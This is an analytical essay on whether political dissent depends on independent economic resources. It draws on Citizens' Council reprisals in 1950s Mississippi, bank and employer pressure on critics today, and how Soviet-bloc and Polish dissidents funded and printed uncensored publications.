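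After the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, white people in Mississippi founded the first Citizens' Council to resist the ruling, and the movement spread across the South. Halberstam (1956), in *The White Citizens Councils*, described the members as respectable citizens who shunned the violence of the Ku Klux Klan. They could use economic pressure instead. In The Saturday Evening Post's *The Deep South Says 'Never'*, one member told a reporter that white people controlled the county's money and that the Council would make it hard for any Black supporter of desegregation "to find and hold a job, get credit, or renew a mortgage".

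In the summer of 1955, 53 Black residents of Yazoo City, Mississippi, signed the local NAACP branch's petition to integrate the schools. The White Citizens Council printed their names in a full-page newspaper advertisement. Council members then fired signers who worked for them or got other employers to fire theirs (Halberstam, quoted in Eschaton, *White Citizens Councils*, 2010).

Signers of the petition who owned businesses fared no better. The historian Charles Bolton, quoted in *On July 11,1954, the first White Citizens Council organized in Indianola, Mississippi*, writes that a bank president told every customer on the list to withdraw their money. James Wright, a plumber, lost his white customers, a wholesaler refused to sell him supplies, and his grocer told him a loaf of bread would now cost a dollar. He left for Detroit. A Black grocer took his name off the petition after his wholesalers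 cut him off, but this didn't help, and he left town too. Punishing a man who has already backed down gives the other signers less reason to withdraw, but it is a powerful warning to anyone thinking of signing the next petition.

Accounts differ on how many of the 53 signers withdrew. Halberstam gives 51. Roy Wilkins, who led the NAACP, also said in 1957 that only two signatures remained, and that one of the holdouts supported himself by helping his wife sell mail-order cosmetics. The Equal Justice Initiative's *First White Citizens’ Council Forms to Oppose School Integration*, a much later summary, says that all 53 withdrew. The figure of 51 is better supported because two accounts from within two years of the petition give it, though the last two signers may have withdrawn later. The 200-member NAACP branch collapsed.

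Southern School News (1954) reported that all 30 signers of a petition in Walthall County, Mississippi, also withdrew their names after white leaders protested, and that the signers said they had not known what was in it. Some may have misunderstood the petition, but people under this much pressure would have said so whether or not it was true.

Nick Roberts, a member of the Yazoo City Council, argued that an employer naturally doesn't want to keep a man who is working against what the employer believes in. This argument is serious because employers have political freedom too. If one plumbing wholesaler refuses to deal with a critic, the critic can buy pipe elsewhere. The refusals in Yazoo City did so much damage because the people refused had no alternatives.

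### Why separate owners act as one

Suppose a dissenter applies to 20 employers, each with an 80 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2 percent. If they act together, so that one decision settles every application, the chance is 80 percent. Coordination makes the dissenter nearly seventy times as likely to end up without a job, even though each employer is no more likely to refuse.

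Even a small risk that employers will act together makes it much more likely that all of them will refuse. If that risk is one in ten, the overall chance that all refuse is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.012, or about 9 percent. With 200 employers, it would still be 8 percent. Past a certain point, adding employers barely helps dissenters, and making it harder for employers to act together would help them much more.

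Employers can also shut a dissenter out without coordinating, if each is hostile enough. If each of 20 employers independently refuses with a probability of 0.99, all 20 refuse about 82 percent of the time. Members of the Council in Yazoo City pressed other employers to fire people, though the Council falsely denied using economic force and said it had only provided information to which the public reacted. But because nearly every white employer in town opposed integration, the advertisement might have been enough without that pressure.

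Private owners can punish only the dissenters they can identify, so they often need a list of names first. Governments have sometimes made private reprisals possible by demanding membership lists. In 1956, Louisiana demanded the names and addresses of all NAACP members, and when a few branches complied, the White Citizens' Councils organized reprisals against their members, according to the Civil Rights Movement Archive. Two years later, the Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP to hand over its membership list, partly because members had lost their jobs after earlier disclosures.

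For a boycott to hold, owners also need a reason not to break it. Friedman was right that anyone who breaks a boycott can profit from it, as long as nobody finds out. A film studio could hide who wrote a script, but in a small town everyone can see which plumber serves a boycotted household. People who stayed out of a boycott could become targets themselves. In November 1957, the Klan handed out pamphlets around Birmingham, Alabama, that told white employers to dismiss all their Black workers and threatened to boycott those who did not. *Intimidation Reprisal and Violence in the South's Racial Crisis*, by the American Friends Service Committee, the National Council of Churches and the Southern Regional Council, lists this among 530 incidents from 1955 to 1958. American RadioWorks' *Mississippi* describes how segregationists also ostracized white people who would not join them.

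Officials often took part directly. The historian Stephanie Rolph writes in Mississippi History Now that elected officials, police and business leaders worked together in the Councils to find activists and threaten them economically. In late 1960 a state agency, the Sovereignty Commission, began paying $5,000 a month for the Council's radio and television program, according to *Citadel of the Citizens Council* (1961). A defender of Friedman can say that Mississippi was a poor example of a market society, since its government kept most Black people from voting and sided with those punishing them. This objection is only partly fair, because the bankers and wholesalers of Yazoo City were private owners who gave up paying customers for a political end without needing orders to do so.

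Law can also restrain private owners. *Encouraged by a Little Progress* (Saunders, 2012) recounts how county officials and businesses in Fayette and Haywood counties, Tennessee, imposed an economic embargo on Black residents who tried to register to vote. Landlords evicted sharecroppers, some of whom moved into tents on a Black farmer's land. The federal government sued under a new civil rights law, and in 1962 landowners agreed to a court order that barred them from punishing people for voting. The order came more than a year after the evictions and did not cover other forms of dissent.

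### The counter-boycott in Orangeburg

In Orangeburg, South Carolina, the same tactics were less successful. After Black residents signed a petition for integration in 1955, white businesses cut off credit, evicted tenants and refused to supply Black merchants. Distributors stopped delivering fuel to the gas station of James Sulton, the treasurer of the local NAACP. The NAACP responded with its own boycott, limited to the 23 worst offenders because Black residents could not avoid every white business. According to Stories of Struggle's *Squeezing Back*, 95 percent of Black residents complied. The merchants lost money and began to suspect one another of keeping Black customers. About half of the signers eventually withdrew, but the petition survived.

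The 95 percent figure may be unreliable, since it seems to come from the boycott's own organizers. Still, the Orangeburg petition did much better than the one in Yazoo City. A Black majority cannot fully explain the difference, because Yazoo County had one too. Orangeburg also had two Black colleges, whose students joined the boycott, although one was a state college and expelled the student leader the next year.

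Even poor people with no property or savings have some power as customers. But the two sides in Orangeburg faced different risks. A bakery that loses its Black customers sells less bread, while a gas station that cannot buy gas has to close.

Boycott organizers also have to keep their supporters from breaking the boycott, and their methods can resemble the Council's. In Claiborne County, Mississippi, where Black residents began boycotting white merchants in 1966, volunteers stood outside the stores and wrote down the names of Black shoppers, which others read out at meetings. A state court ordered the organizers to pay the merchants more than a million dollars. In 1982, the US Supreme Court overturned the judgment, ruling that the Constitution protects a peaceful political boycott. A law against every coordinated refusal to deal would have stopped both the Council in Orangeburg and the people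 resisting it.

### Land in Holmes County

Holmes County, Mississippi, which borders Yazoo County, was 72 percent Black in the early 1960s, but fewer than 1 percent of eligible Black residents were registered to vote, according to the Jackson Free Press. It still had one of the strongest local civil rights movements in the state, with landowning farmers at its core.

Oxford American's *The Dimming Mystique of Mileston* (2020) relates that in the late 1930s a New Deal agency bought 10,000 acres of plantation land at Mileston, Mississippi, and invested $886,436 so that 110 families of Black sharecroppers could become owners. The families bought their farms with low-interest government loans and set up a cooperative. Local white politicians saw such projects as a threat, and a Mississippi congressman passed on complaints that a similar one was "a hot-bed of radicalism".

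In April 1963, farmers from Mileston, Mississippi, led by Hartman Turnbow, went to the county seat to register to vote. Soon afterward, attackers firebombed Turnbow's house, and he drove them off with a rifle. The sheriff then arrested Turnbow on suspicion of burning his own home. *Dirt and Deeds in Mississippi* (Minter and Honey, 2017) describes how landowners housed visiting activists and guarded them with guns. In 1967, the county elected Robert Clark, the first Black member of the state legislature since Reconstruction. Clark's great-grandfather had bought the family's land from his former master.

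These farmers had no employer to fire them and no landlord to evict them. Their crop was also anonymous. Friedman observes that a person who buys bread does not know whether a communist or an anti-communist grew the wheat, and the same is true of cotton. James Wright the plumber had owned his business, but he needed local white customers and a local wholesaler, whereas the farmers had a government lender in Washington and a crop that sold far outside the county.

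In a 1979 evaluation of the New Deal settlements, Lester Salamon argued that officials had judged the program too early when they wrote it off as an expensive failure. It had created a group of Black landowners who kept much of their land and took a leading part in the civil rights movement a generation later. The families at Mileston may have been unusual, because the government chose them and because people who want their own farm may be bolder than others. Their farms were also close together, which made them easier to defend. But The New Republic reports that Black farm owners elsewhere in the South used their independence in the same way.

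Providence, another property in Holmes County, shows that owning land was not always enough. It was an interracial cooperative farm with a credit union and a desegregated clinic, which depended on patients whom opponents could frighten away. In 1955, a mass meeting of white residents told the two white families who ran the farm to leave, and it eventually succumbed to boycotts and threats, according to the Project on Lived Theology's *Remaking the Rural South*.

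The farmers' independence began with public money, which matters for the thesis. Their opponents, the county and the state, could not call in a federal loan, and once a family had paid for the land, Washington could not easily take it back either. A later federal program gave much weaker protection because its grants had to be renewed, while a deed stays valid without further action. The Child Development Group of Mississippi, which ran preschools under the Head Start program, employed many people close to the movement. Mississippi's segregationist politicians objected, and the money went to a rival organization. The group closed at the end of 1967 (Miller 2026, *A Powerful Chronicle of Black Resilience in Holmes County, MS*).

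Federal farm programs reached many white families but never helped most Black farmers much. Grim, a historian of these programs, writes that for most Black farmers the New Deal "is yet to come". The NAACP tried to provide private credit by asking supporters around the country to deposit money in a Black-owned bank in Memphis, which then lent to people whose local banks had refused them for political reasons. The bank lent only against good collateral, so it could help a farmer with land but not a cook who had lost her job.

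### Political pressure at work today

In the United States, the constitutional right to free speech protects people from the government but not from private employers. Marvin Pickering, the Illinois teacher, won his case because a public school board had fired him, and a private school teacher could not have sued on the same grounds. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Private Government* (2017) that most American workers live under a kind of dictatorship at work, because their bosses can dismiss them for almost any reason, including what they say in their free time. She estimates that only about half have even partial legal protection for such speech.

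The usual reply is that workers can quit, but Anderson answers that nobody would deny that Mussolini was a dictator just because Italians could emigrate. The economist Tyler Cowen, in a response printed in the same book, argues that changing jobs is much easier than changing countries, and that employers who mistreat staff find it harder to recruit. Cowen is right that changing jobs is easier, but how much easier depends on how the next employer feels about the same opinions. As with the 20 employers, a worker is fairly safe if an eccentric view annoys one boss, but not if most bosses dislike the view, as they do support for a union.

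Alexander Hertel-Fernandez surveyed workers and managers for *Politics at Work* (2018). About a quarter of American workers said their employer had tried to involve them in politics, for example by asking them to contact a member of Congress or telling them how an election would affect the company. Most of these messages were mild, but a minority mentioned possible job losses, closures or cuts in hours. Workers who feared for their jobs were more likely to do as the employer asked. Such pressure might win the employer supporters without silencing anyone, so it is weaker evidence about dissent than a dismissal would be. But an employee who has just been told what the company wants from Congress is unlikely to campaign openly for the opposite.

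Employers may punish critics of the government because their own business depends on it. In 2017, Juli Briskman raised her middle finger at President Trump's motorcade, and a photograph spread around the world. Her employer, a federal contractor, made her resign, though no official seems to have asked for her dismissal. She said her managers had been afraid of losing government business. Strangers donated money, she found other work, and two years later voters elected her to her county's governing board.

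Officials were more open about using employers to punish speech in September 2025, after a gunman murdered the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Vice President JD Vance urged people who saw anyone celebrating the murder to call that person's employer. Reuters later counted more than 600 people who had lost their jobs or faced other punishment over comments about Kirk. Some had praised the killing, while others had only criticized Kirk's views. The head of the federal agency that licenses broadcasters threatened action over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, and the ABC network took Kimmel's show off the air. It brought the show back within a week, after many viewers had canceled subscriptions to services owned by Disney, ABC's parent company. A schoolteacher or nurse does not have millions of viewers who can put pressure on an employer, as Kimmel did.

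### Banks and payment companies

A movement that loses its bank account may be unable to pay its staff or accept donations. There are far fewer payment companies than employers, and they all answer to regulators, so they presumably act together more often than employers do.

Some refusals are a bank's own decision. In 2023, the private bank Coutts closed the account of Nigel Farage, a British politician who had campaigned to leave the European Union. The bank had commercial reasons, but internal documents showed that it also objected to his views. Farage said several other banks then turned him down. The government was the largest shareholder in Coutts's parent company, but ministers took Farage's side, and the parent company's chief executive resigned. Most customers could not have drawn national attention to their bank's decision.

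Financial companies refused to serve WikiLeaks after political pressure, but without a formal order. In late November 2010, the organization began publishing secret American diplomatic cables. The State Department said in a letter that WikiLeaks held them illegally, and PayPal cited this letter when it closed the organization's account a few days later. Visa, Mastercard and Bank of America soon stopped handling its donations too. The companies kept up the blockade even though no court had convicted WikiLeaks and the Treasury said in January 2011 that it had no grounds for putting the organization on its sanctions list. WikiLeaks said that it had lost 95 percent of its revenue, and it suspended publishing for a time in late 2011. Thousands of banks issue Visa and Mastercard cards, but donors could not avoid the blockade by switching banks, because the payments all ran through the same two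 networks. In 2013, Iceland's Supreme Court ordered Visa's local partner to process the donations again.

In 2024, the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials may criticize a group but may not coerce private companies into punishing it for its views. The case was brought by the National Rifle Association, which campaigns against gun control. In 2018, New York's financial regulator had urged banks and insurers to reconsider doing business with the association. The association claimed that the regulator had also privately offered to be lenient with insurers that dropped it. The rule is hard to apply, because a company that fears its regulator may comply without being explicitly threatened.

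In January 2022, truckers and others who opposed vaccine requirements occupied the center of Ottawa, and related protests later blocked border crossings. After talks with the police, the fundraising site GoFundMe chose to stop a campaign that had raised about 10 million Canadian dollars. Donors moved to another site, and an Ontario court froze that money at the province's request. On February 14, Canada's federal government declared an emergency, and the next day it ordered banks to freeze the accounts of people taking part in the banned protests. The banks needed no court order, and customers could not sue them for complying. They froze about 280 accounts, some of which protesters shared with their spouses, so the measure cut off household money as well as campaign funds. Protesters could not avoid the freeze by switching banks, because the order applied to every bank.

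The government argued that it was stopping an illegal blockade, not suppressing an opinion. Most of the accounts were open again within about ten days. In 2023, a public inquiry concluded, with some reluctance, that the emergency declaration had been justified. But in January 2024, a federal judge ruled that the declaration had been unreasonable and that the measures had violated freedom of expression because they also covered people who had only stood peacefully at the protests. An appeals court upheld the ruling in January 2026, almost four years after police cleared the streets.

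## How Soviet-bloc dissidents found resources without legal property

A Canadian protester with a frozen bank account could still earn cash from a private employer. Few people in the Soviet bloc could, because the state owned nearly every factory, printing works, paper mill and meeting hall. Soviet dissidents nevertheless published a human rights bulletin for almost fifteen years, and Poles built an opposition with millions of members. If dissent requires independent economic resources, there should have been little or none under these conditions.

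Communist law banned private ownership of most factories and presses, but citizens could own typewriters, radios and savings, and could spend their wages without telling an employer what the money was for. Whether dissent in the bloc refutes the thesis depends partly on how much these small possessions mattered.

### Dismissed, then prosecuted for not working

In February 1964, a Leningrad court tried the poet Joseph Brodsky, aged 23, for "parasitism". The decree, quoted in The Moscow Times' *Salon*, was aimed at people "avoiding socially beneficial labor". Vigdorova's *The trial of Joseph Brodsky, 18 February 1964 (excerpt)*, a journalist's record of the hearing, shows that Brodsky said he wrote and translated poems and had contracts with a publisher. The judge asked whether the contracts paid enough to live on, and then, "And who said you're a poet?" In practice, the Writers' Union decided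 who was a writer by profession, and Brodsky was not a member. The court sentenced him to five years of exile and hard labor, which the authorities cut short after a year and a half.

Brodsky's offense was in effect to live on occasional contracts instead of a regular job. He had not organized any opposition. A government needs a law against living this way only if some people can manage it, so the parasitism laws are evidence that the Soviet state was not quite a sole provider.

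For known dissidents, the same laws made dismissal more dangerous. Alexander Ginzburg had served five years for compiling a record of a political trial. According to *The Arrest of Ginzburg, February 1977*, a report in the underground bulletin *Chronicle of Current Events*, after his release in 1972 he met obstacles whenever he applied for even the most unskilled job, while officials tried to prosecute him for being unemployed.

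The Czechoslovak authorities had people dismissed from their jobs for signing Charter 77, a manifesto asking the government to respect the human rights agreements it had ratified. The Press' *Activists sacked* (1977), a Reuters report, said that at least ten signatories had lost their jobs in the preceding weeks and another ten had received notice in January. When a state record company dismissed Ivan Medek, 25 of his colleagues wrote to the director asking for him back. The company then fired three of them and demoted four, and others withdrew their names after repeated threats (Marxists Internet Archive's *Special Dossier Charter 77 Political Unemployment 1978*). Czechoslovakia had about 15 million people. Country Studies' *Dissent and Independent Activity* reports that the Charter had over 800 signatures by the end of 1977 but still fewer than 1,200 in 1985.

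Most of those dismissed became stokers, night watchmen and cleaners, and so avoided the starvation that Trotsky had predicted for Stalin's opponents. Miloslav Vlk, a priest who later became a cardinal, washed shop windows in Prague and heard confessions between one window and the next (TVP Weekly's *Czech freedom fighters Petruška Šustrová and others*). Labor was scarce, and communist governments boasted that they had abolished unemployment. A boiler room was warm and mostly unsupervised, so a stoker could write there.

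The state provided these jobs and could have taken them away too. But once it had reduced a philosopher to shoveling coal, it had little left to threaten him with short of prison. Dismissal was therefore a much more effective threat against people who had not yet signed anything, such as Medek's colleagues, than against committed dissidents.

Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who became the best-known Soviet dissident, had a more secure income. He belonged to the Soviet Academy of Sciences, which paid its members a stipend for life and could expel them only by a secret vote. It never expelled him, even while the government kept him in internal exile from 1980 to 1986. Like Hamilton's judges, he lived on public money that officials could not easily cut off.

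Other dissidents gave private lessons or translated books that were published under the name of a friend in better standing. Prisoners' families often depended on gifts. In 1974, the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn set up a fund for them with the foreign royalties from *The Gulag Archipelago*, his history of the Soviet labor camps. The fund also took donations, and under its statute recipients owed nothing in return (Crowfoot (2018), in *History of the Russian Social Fund*).

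Ginzburg ran the fund inside the Soviet Union. The day before his arrest in February 1977, he told reporters that it had received and distributed 270,000 roubles in three years. About 70,000 of this came from a thousand donors within the country, who gave an average of about 70 roubles each, or roughly half a month's average pay. The fund had helped 134 prisoners and their families in 1974, more than 700 families in 1975 and 629 in 1976, which implies at most about 185 roubles a year for each family, not much more than one month's average wage. According to KHPG's *Solzhenitsyn Foundation (The Public Foundation for Political Prisoners and Their Families)*, the money covered needs such as relatives' visits to the camps, court costs and a lump sum on release. Most families must therefore have lived mainly on other wages or on help from relatives.

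The Soviet authorities could not seize royalties in a foreign bank, so they prosecuted the people who distributed the money. Courts sentenced Ginzburg to eight years and a later administrator, Sergei Khodorovich, to three. In 1984, the government amended the criminal code to cover activity funded from abroad, a forerunner of Russia's present foreign-agent law.

### Six copies at a time

*Samizdat*, Russian for "self-published", meant copying uncensored texts privately and passing them on. The best-documented case, the *Chronicle of Current Events*, first appeared in April 1968 and reported searches, trials and camp conditions without comment.

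To produce an issue of the *Chronicle of Current Events*, the editors and a few trusted helpers interleaved paper with carbon paper in a typewriter and struck the keys hard, which gave one top copy and five carbons. Each of the six went to a different person, who typed another six (Chronicle of Current Events' *The "Chronicle" in Russian*). In an interview with Kristen Alfaro, the literary scholar Ann Komaromi explains that thin onionskin paper was best because it allowed more carbons and was easy to hide, but people used whatever they could get. Authors and editors sometimes paid typists, most of them women. Others retyped a text simply because they wanted more people to see it.

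News traveled back the same way. A reader who knew of an arrest told whoever had supplied the copy, who passed the news up the chain. Most participants needed to know only their neighbors, so they could not betray the editors even if they talked. Within a year, the bulletin carried reports from 34 places, and within ten years from 233, according to NeMoskva (2024).

If everyone in the chain makes six copies, the first typing produces 6, and the next three rounds produce 36, 216 and 1,296. By then, 259 people have typed the whole issue. Samizdat took almost no money but a lot of labor, and every retyping could introduce mistakes. Long books were even harder to reproduce. The historian Anne Applebaum, quoted in an article in the UNT Web Archive, writes that readers of *The Gulag Archipelago* usually had 24 hours before they had to pass it on.

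Foreign broadcasters reached far more people than typists could. Travelers and diplomats took copies of the *Chronicle* abroad, and Radio Liberty, which the US Congress funded, read issues aloud to listeners in the Soviet Union. To reach these listeners, the dissidents relied on a means of publishing that the Soviet government did not own, although the government could jam the signal.

The *Chronicle* ran to 65 issues, one of which the police seized before it could circulate (Voci libere in URSS's *Khronika tekuschikh sobytii*). It stopped for over a year in the early 1970s, when the KGB threatened to arrest people for each new issue. The government never managed to deprive it of paper or typewriters, but it ended in 1983, after the arrest of its last editor, because no one was left who was free to edit it.

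Romania also tried to control typewriters, and from April 28, 1983, a decree required all citizens to register theirs with the police (Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter*). Associated Press' *From typewriters registered with police to smart phones* (2014) reports that shops did not sell typewriters and that owners had to register every year and explain why they needed one. The police also kept samples of type so that they could trace a leaflet to its machine. Romania had much less samizdat than other communist countries. Radio Romania International's *The Underground Press in Communist Romania* attributes this mainly to the country's political police, the most repressive in the bloc, so it is unclear how much the register added.

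### Where Polish publishers got presses and paper

In 1976, two groups of young people separately smuggled duplicating machines into Poland, so dissidents there no longer had to rely on typewriters. Doucette argues in *Books Are Weapons* (2017) that the machines made Poland's opposition unlike any other in the bloc, because its publishers could print longer texts in large numbers and sell them to strangers.

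Other printers built their own equipment. Bronisław Wildstein, a student activist in Kraków, remembers making a wooden frame and stretching stocking fabric over it, which produced 100 to 200 copies per set-up (Bush Center's *Bronislaw Wildstein Underground Publications*). His group also made deals with people at factories to borrow machines overnight.

*Podziemne drukarstwo we Wrocławiu na przykładzie największych inicjatyw wydawniczych* (Dworaczek 2016), a study of underground printing in Wrocław, explains a more advanced version of the frame. Printers coated flour-sifting gauze with a light-sensitive emulsion, laid a transparency with black letters on top, and shone a strong lamp through it. The light hardened the emulsion everywhere except under the letters, and water then washed away the unhardened parts, leaving a stencil. One person spread ink across the stencil and another pulled out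 each printed sheet. The method was silent and easy to learn. The activist Barbara Sarapuk taught about a hundred courses in it between 1983 and 1989.

The state controlled the sale of paper and printing supplies, so publishers bought paper on the black market. In *Solidarity and the Underground Press* (Dudek 2015), a former underground editor says that some used a floor-cleaning paste as ink, which left thousands of books smelling of clean floors. From about 1983, supporters also smuggled in offset presses, mostly from Scandinavia. The underground weekly *Tygodnik Mazowsze* printed between 20,000 and 50,000 copies of each issue. Producing even 20,000 on typewriters, six copies at a time, would have meant typing the whole issue more than 3,000 times every week.

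Many of the best-printed books came off the state's own presses. The Wrocław publisher Aspekt produced all but one of its titles at the printing works of the city's Academy of Physical Education, where a professional printer, Roman Jędrzejczak, did the work and could divert paper and other materials. Staff at state works elsewhere took similar jobs for extra pay. Another publisher repaired a broken offset press, making the missing parts at a state electronics factory, and printed one book before the police took the press. He then switched to state printing works, which were easier to use and also safer, because the noise of a press would not attract attention there as it might in a cellar.

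State employers unknowingly contributed time as well. Many of Wrocław's underground publishers worked at universities or research institutes. An employee of the medical academy said the work took up almost all his time, but luckily he and his colleagues all had university jobs. Jacek Mulak of Aspekt, a physicist at the Academy of Sciences, returned to physics only after 1990. Printers sometimes had to shut themselves away for days, which no employer would have overlooked, and in the 1970s they were the only activists in Wrocław whom the movement paid.

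The Sejm Library's *Victory of Free Speech* (2019) gives estimates of almost 5,500 underground periodicals and about 6,500 book titles for 1976 to 1990. Some of this publishing was less independent than it looked. Before August 1980, the student publisher in Kraków brought out more books than its counterparts in cities of similar size. From 1978, its head was a secret police informer, and Dworaczek suggests that the police let it operate because they preferred a press they could watch.

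### Money from readers, members and abroad

Friedman said that a capitalist publisher will print a book it disagrees with if enough readers will pay. Polish underground publishers also lived on sales, although Poland's economy was supposed to have no such market. Aspekt, one of these publishers, kept accounts, which was rare because the police could have used them. It printed about 100,000 books on ten tonnes of paper, and each title had to earn enough to pay for the next. In the mid-1980s, some books cost 1,000 zlotys, about a day's pay, and a whole print run could be worth a million zlotys.

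These sales let the opposition grow without rich patrons. *Books Are Weapons* describes the readers, who numbered thousands in the 1970s and millions in the 1980s, as a national network that financed the opposition. Most of them earned their money from the state, but the state could not tell whether they then spent it on bread or banned novels.

In June 1976, Polish workers protested against a rise in food prices, and the authorities jailed or dismissed many of them. That September, a group of intellectuals founded the Workers' Defense Committee (KOR), which collected donations to support the workers' families and pay for fines and lawyers. Managers could still dismiss a worker, but donors now shared the financial loss. KOR also showed workers that intellectuals would help them, which mattered when the next strikes came.

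Those strikes produced Solidarity in August 1980, the first independent trade union in the communist world. It soon had about ten million members, who paid their dues out of state wages. Contrary to what Friedman had expected, a socialist state was in effect paying the people who financed its opposition. The state tolerated this because the strikers could shut down the shipyards and mines, and it could hardly dismiss ten million people. Only about a hundred uncensored periodicals had appeared in the four years before the strikes, but in 1981, with the union legal, the number reached 1,896.

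Union dues were much less secure in a bank account than in members' pockets. In December 1981, the Polish government declared martial law, suspended Solidarity and froze its money. Leaders of the Wrocław branch had guessed this would happen, and ten days earlier they had withdrawn the branch's funds from the state bank in cash and taken them to the archbishop, who hid them. Elsewhere, activists went back to collecting smaller sums by hand in the factories to help colleagues who were in prison or out of work.

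Help from the West came from many sources. The émigré Jerzy Giedroyc founded the monthly *Kultura* in 1947 and soon moved it to Paris. It published writers whom the censors banned, and underground publishers reprinted its books. The CIA secretly paid to send Western books to readers in Eastern Europe. After Poland declared martial law, American and European unions and the National Endowment for Democracy sent Solidarity money and equipment. Paweł Sowiński argues in *NOW-a Publishers versus Polish Secret Service, 1982–1989* that support from émigrés in the West was one of the main reasons NOWA, the largest underground publisher, survived.

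Foreign money was probably most valuable for things that zlotys could not buy, such as offset presses and spare parts. Aspekt's accounts show that a publisher with a reliable supply of paper and printing could cover its other costs with money from readers. Solzhenitsyn's fund was different because it helped prisoners' families, who had nothing to sell. About three quarters of its money came from royalties. The dollar figures in Time's *The Shcharansky Trial* imply a larger share, nearly four fifths.

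### Why Poland had the largest opposition

Poland's opposition was far bigger than those of Czechoslovakia and East Germany, although the state owned most industry in all three. Defenders of the thesis can point out that Poles had more resources outside state control. The Catholic Church had kept its buildings, a university and a weekly newspaper, and parishes gave dissidents places to meet and hand out aid. Farmers had kept most of the land, and collective farms never covered more than a tenth of it. Poland also had a large *second economy* of private work and trade outside the state plan, much of it illegal.

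The Church is the strongest part of this explanation, although church resources alone did not produce a large opposition elsewhere. The Protestant churches of East Germany also had their own buildings and money from West Germany. Opposition groups met in these buildings and printed newsletters on parish duplicators under the label "for internal church use only", but they had no more than a few thousand members. Far fewer East Germans than Poles were active churchgoers, and many of the government's critics left for West Germany or were forced out.

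Private farms probably mattered less. Farmers had their own livelihood, but they bought fuel and fertilizer from the state, and the underground press was overwhelmingly urban. Warsaw alone produced about half of the book titles. Dworaczek attributes the large output of Wrocław, Kraków and Warsaw to their having both universities, which supplied the publishers, and big factories, which supplied readers. Most of these publishers and readers worked for the state.

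Hungary suggests that income from the second economy was not enough to produce widespread dissent. By the 1980s, the government openly tolerated private work on the side, and a large share of families earned something from it, yet organized opposition remained small until late in the decade. Side work may even have kept some people out of politics by giving them more to lose and leaving them less time.

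Poland's independent resources were partly a result of earlier opposition. In *Books Are Weapons*, Doucette describes private farming and the Church's autonomy as things that Poles had won. Farmers resisted collectivization in the 1940s and 1950s, and believers constantly pressed for public worship. These resources may have helped later dissidents, but the same traditions of resistance could explain both the resources and the later dissent.

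Doucette gives more weight to history. Poles had run a vast underground state during the Second World War, with its own schools and newspapers. They rose against communist rule in 1956, 1968, 1970, 1976 and 1980 without provoking a Soviet invasion, and sometimes got what they demanded. Czechs and Slovaks had seen a Soviet-led invasion end their reforms in 1968. Having seen protest succeed, Poles had a reason to try it again that did not depend on who paid them.

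A rival explanation, from the historian Stephen Kotkin, is that communist governments fell in 1989 because they could not repay their debts and Moscow stopped supporting them. On this view, Poland's leaders negotiated with Solidarity for much the same reasons. Debt may well explain why they wanted to negotiate, but it does not explain why they had a mass movement to negotiate with, since Hungary owed even more per person and had no comparable movement.

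Differences in repression seem at least as important as differences in property. Sowiński finds that after martial law ended in 1983, the Polish authorities avoided mass arrests and policed underground books by subtler means. A Soviet or Romanian publisher working on the scale of NOWA would have gone to prison for years. Within Poland, the number of uncensored periodicals fell under martial law from 1,896 in 1981 to 954 in 1982, although the state owned about as much of the economy as before.

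### Did the dissidents have independent resources?

A critic of the thesis can cite the Soviet bloc as a counterexample, because dissidents there published, organized and eventually won power in state-owned economies. A defender can reply that these dissidents lived on resources that state planners failed to control. That reply works only if the government could not withhold or take away those resources at will.

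| Resource | Where it came from | What kept it available |
|---|---|---|
| Wages of stokers and university staff | State employers | Labor shortages and inattentive managers |
| Typewriters and home-made frames | Private owners | The police had to find them |
| Printing at state works | State presses and paper | Printers who took a fee and kept quiet |
| Book sales and union dues | Readers and members, mostly on state wages | Cash was hard to trace |
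| Parish rooms | The churches | The political cost of attacking a church |
| Royalties and grants | Foreign publishers, unions and governments | They stayed abroad until couriers brought them in |

Only the foreign money clearly fits the definition of an independent resource, and only until it crossed the border. The Polish Church comes close. Everything else belonged to the state or was something the police could seize as soon as they found it. The early *Chronicle* is the hardest case for the strong version of the thesis. Its editors needed little more than typewriters, paper and evenings after work, all of which the KGB could take and often did, so the strong version is false unless a hidden typewriter counts as an independent resource.

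Defenders of the thesis could count hidden resources as independent, because a government cannot take what it cannot find. This is reasonable, but they would have to give up the claim that dissent needs private property. A public employee protected Aspekt by not doing what his employer wanted. If hidden resources count, dissidents need gaps in the government's control, which can come from private ownership but also from cash, corruption, labor shortages and loyal friends.

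The evidence fits the weak version much better. Medek's colleagues gave way when their jobs were at risk, the Charter stayed small, and a typed bulletin could not reach as many people as a printed weekly. Still, we cannot tell from the bloc how much of the difficulty came from state ownership, because the same governments also jailed their critics. A legal printing press would have made the *Chronicle* easier to produce but would not have kept the editors out of the camps.

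## What cheap digital communication changes

With a phone and an internet connection, the *Chronicle*'s editors could have sent each issue to all their readers at once, without typists or carbon paper. Friedman's campaigner needed money for paper, printing, postage and a hall, and a free post on a social network now seems to replace most of these. If so, dissenters may still need a safe livelihood but much less money.

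Besides publishing, a campaign has to pay to produce a message, reach people, coordinate those who agree and sustain an organization afterwards. Digital technology has reduced these costs by very different amounts.

| Cost | What has become cheap | What still costs money or effort |
|---|---|---|
| Producing a message | Writing, filming and copying | Investigations and reporting |
| Reaching people | Sending it to anyone who is online | Getting them to pay attention |
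| Coordinating them | Announcing a time and place, changing plans | Agreeing on what to do next |
| Sustaining an organization | Collecting small donations | Salaries, lawyers, support for people who lose their jobs |

Money still buys attention. The social network X gives more prominence to replies from paying subscribers, and most large platforms sell advertising. In October 2025, Meta and Google stopped carrying political advertisements in the European Union because they objected to new transparency rules. That left campaigners in 27 countries without their two most important sellers of online advertising.

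### Free access to banned news

Access to uncensored news does not by itself lead people to read it. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, followed 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months and gave a random selection of them a free tool for bypassing China's internet censorship. Nearly half of those students never used it. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a Stanford research brief, reports that fewer than 5 percent of the students who got only the tool used it to read foreign news.

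Chen and Yang also sent some students newsletters about foreign news sites and offered small cash rewards for answering news quizzes. These students' time on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading after the rewards ended. About 23 percent of the newly exposed students later paid for access themselves. They became more critical of the government and more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, but no more likely to plan to protest.

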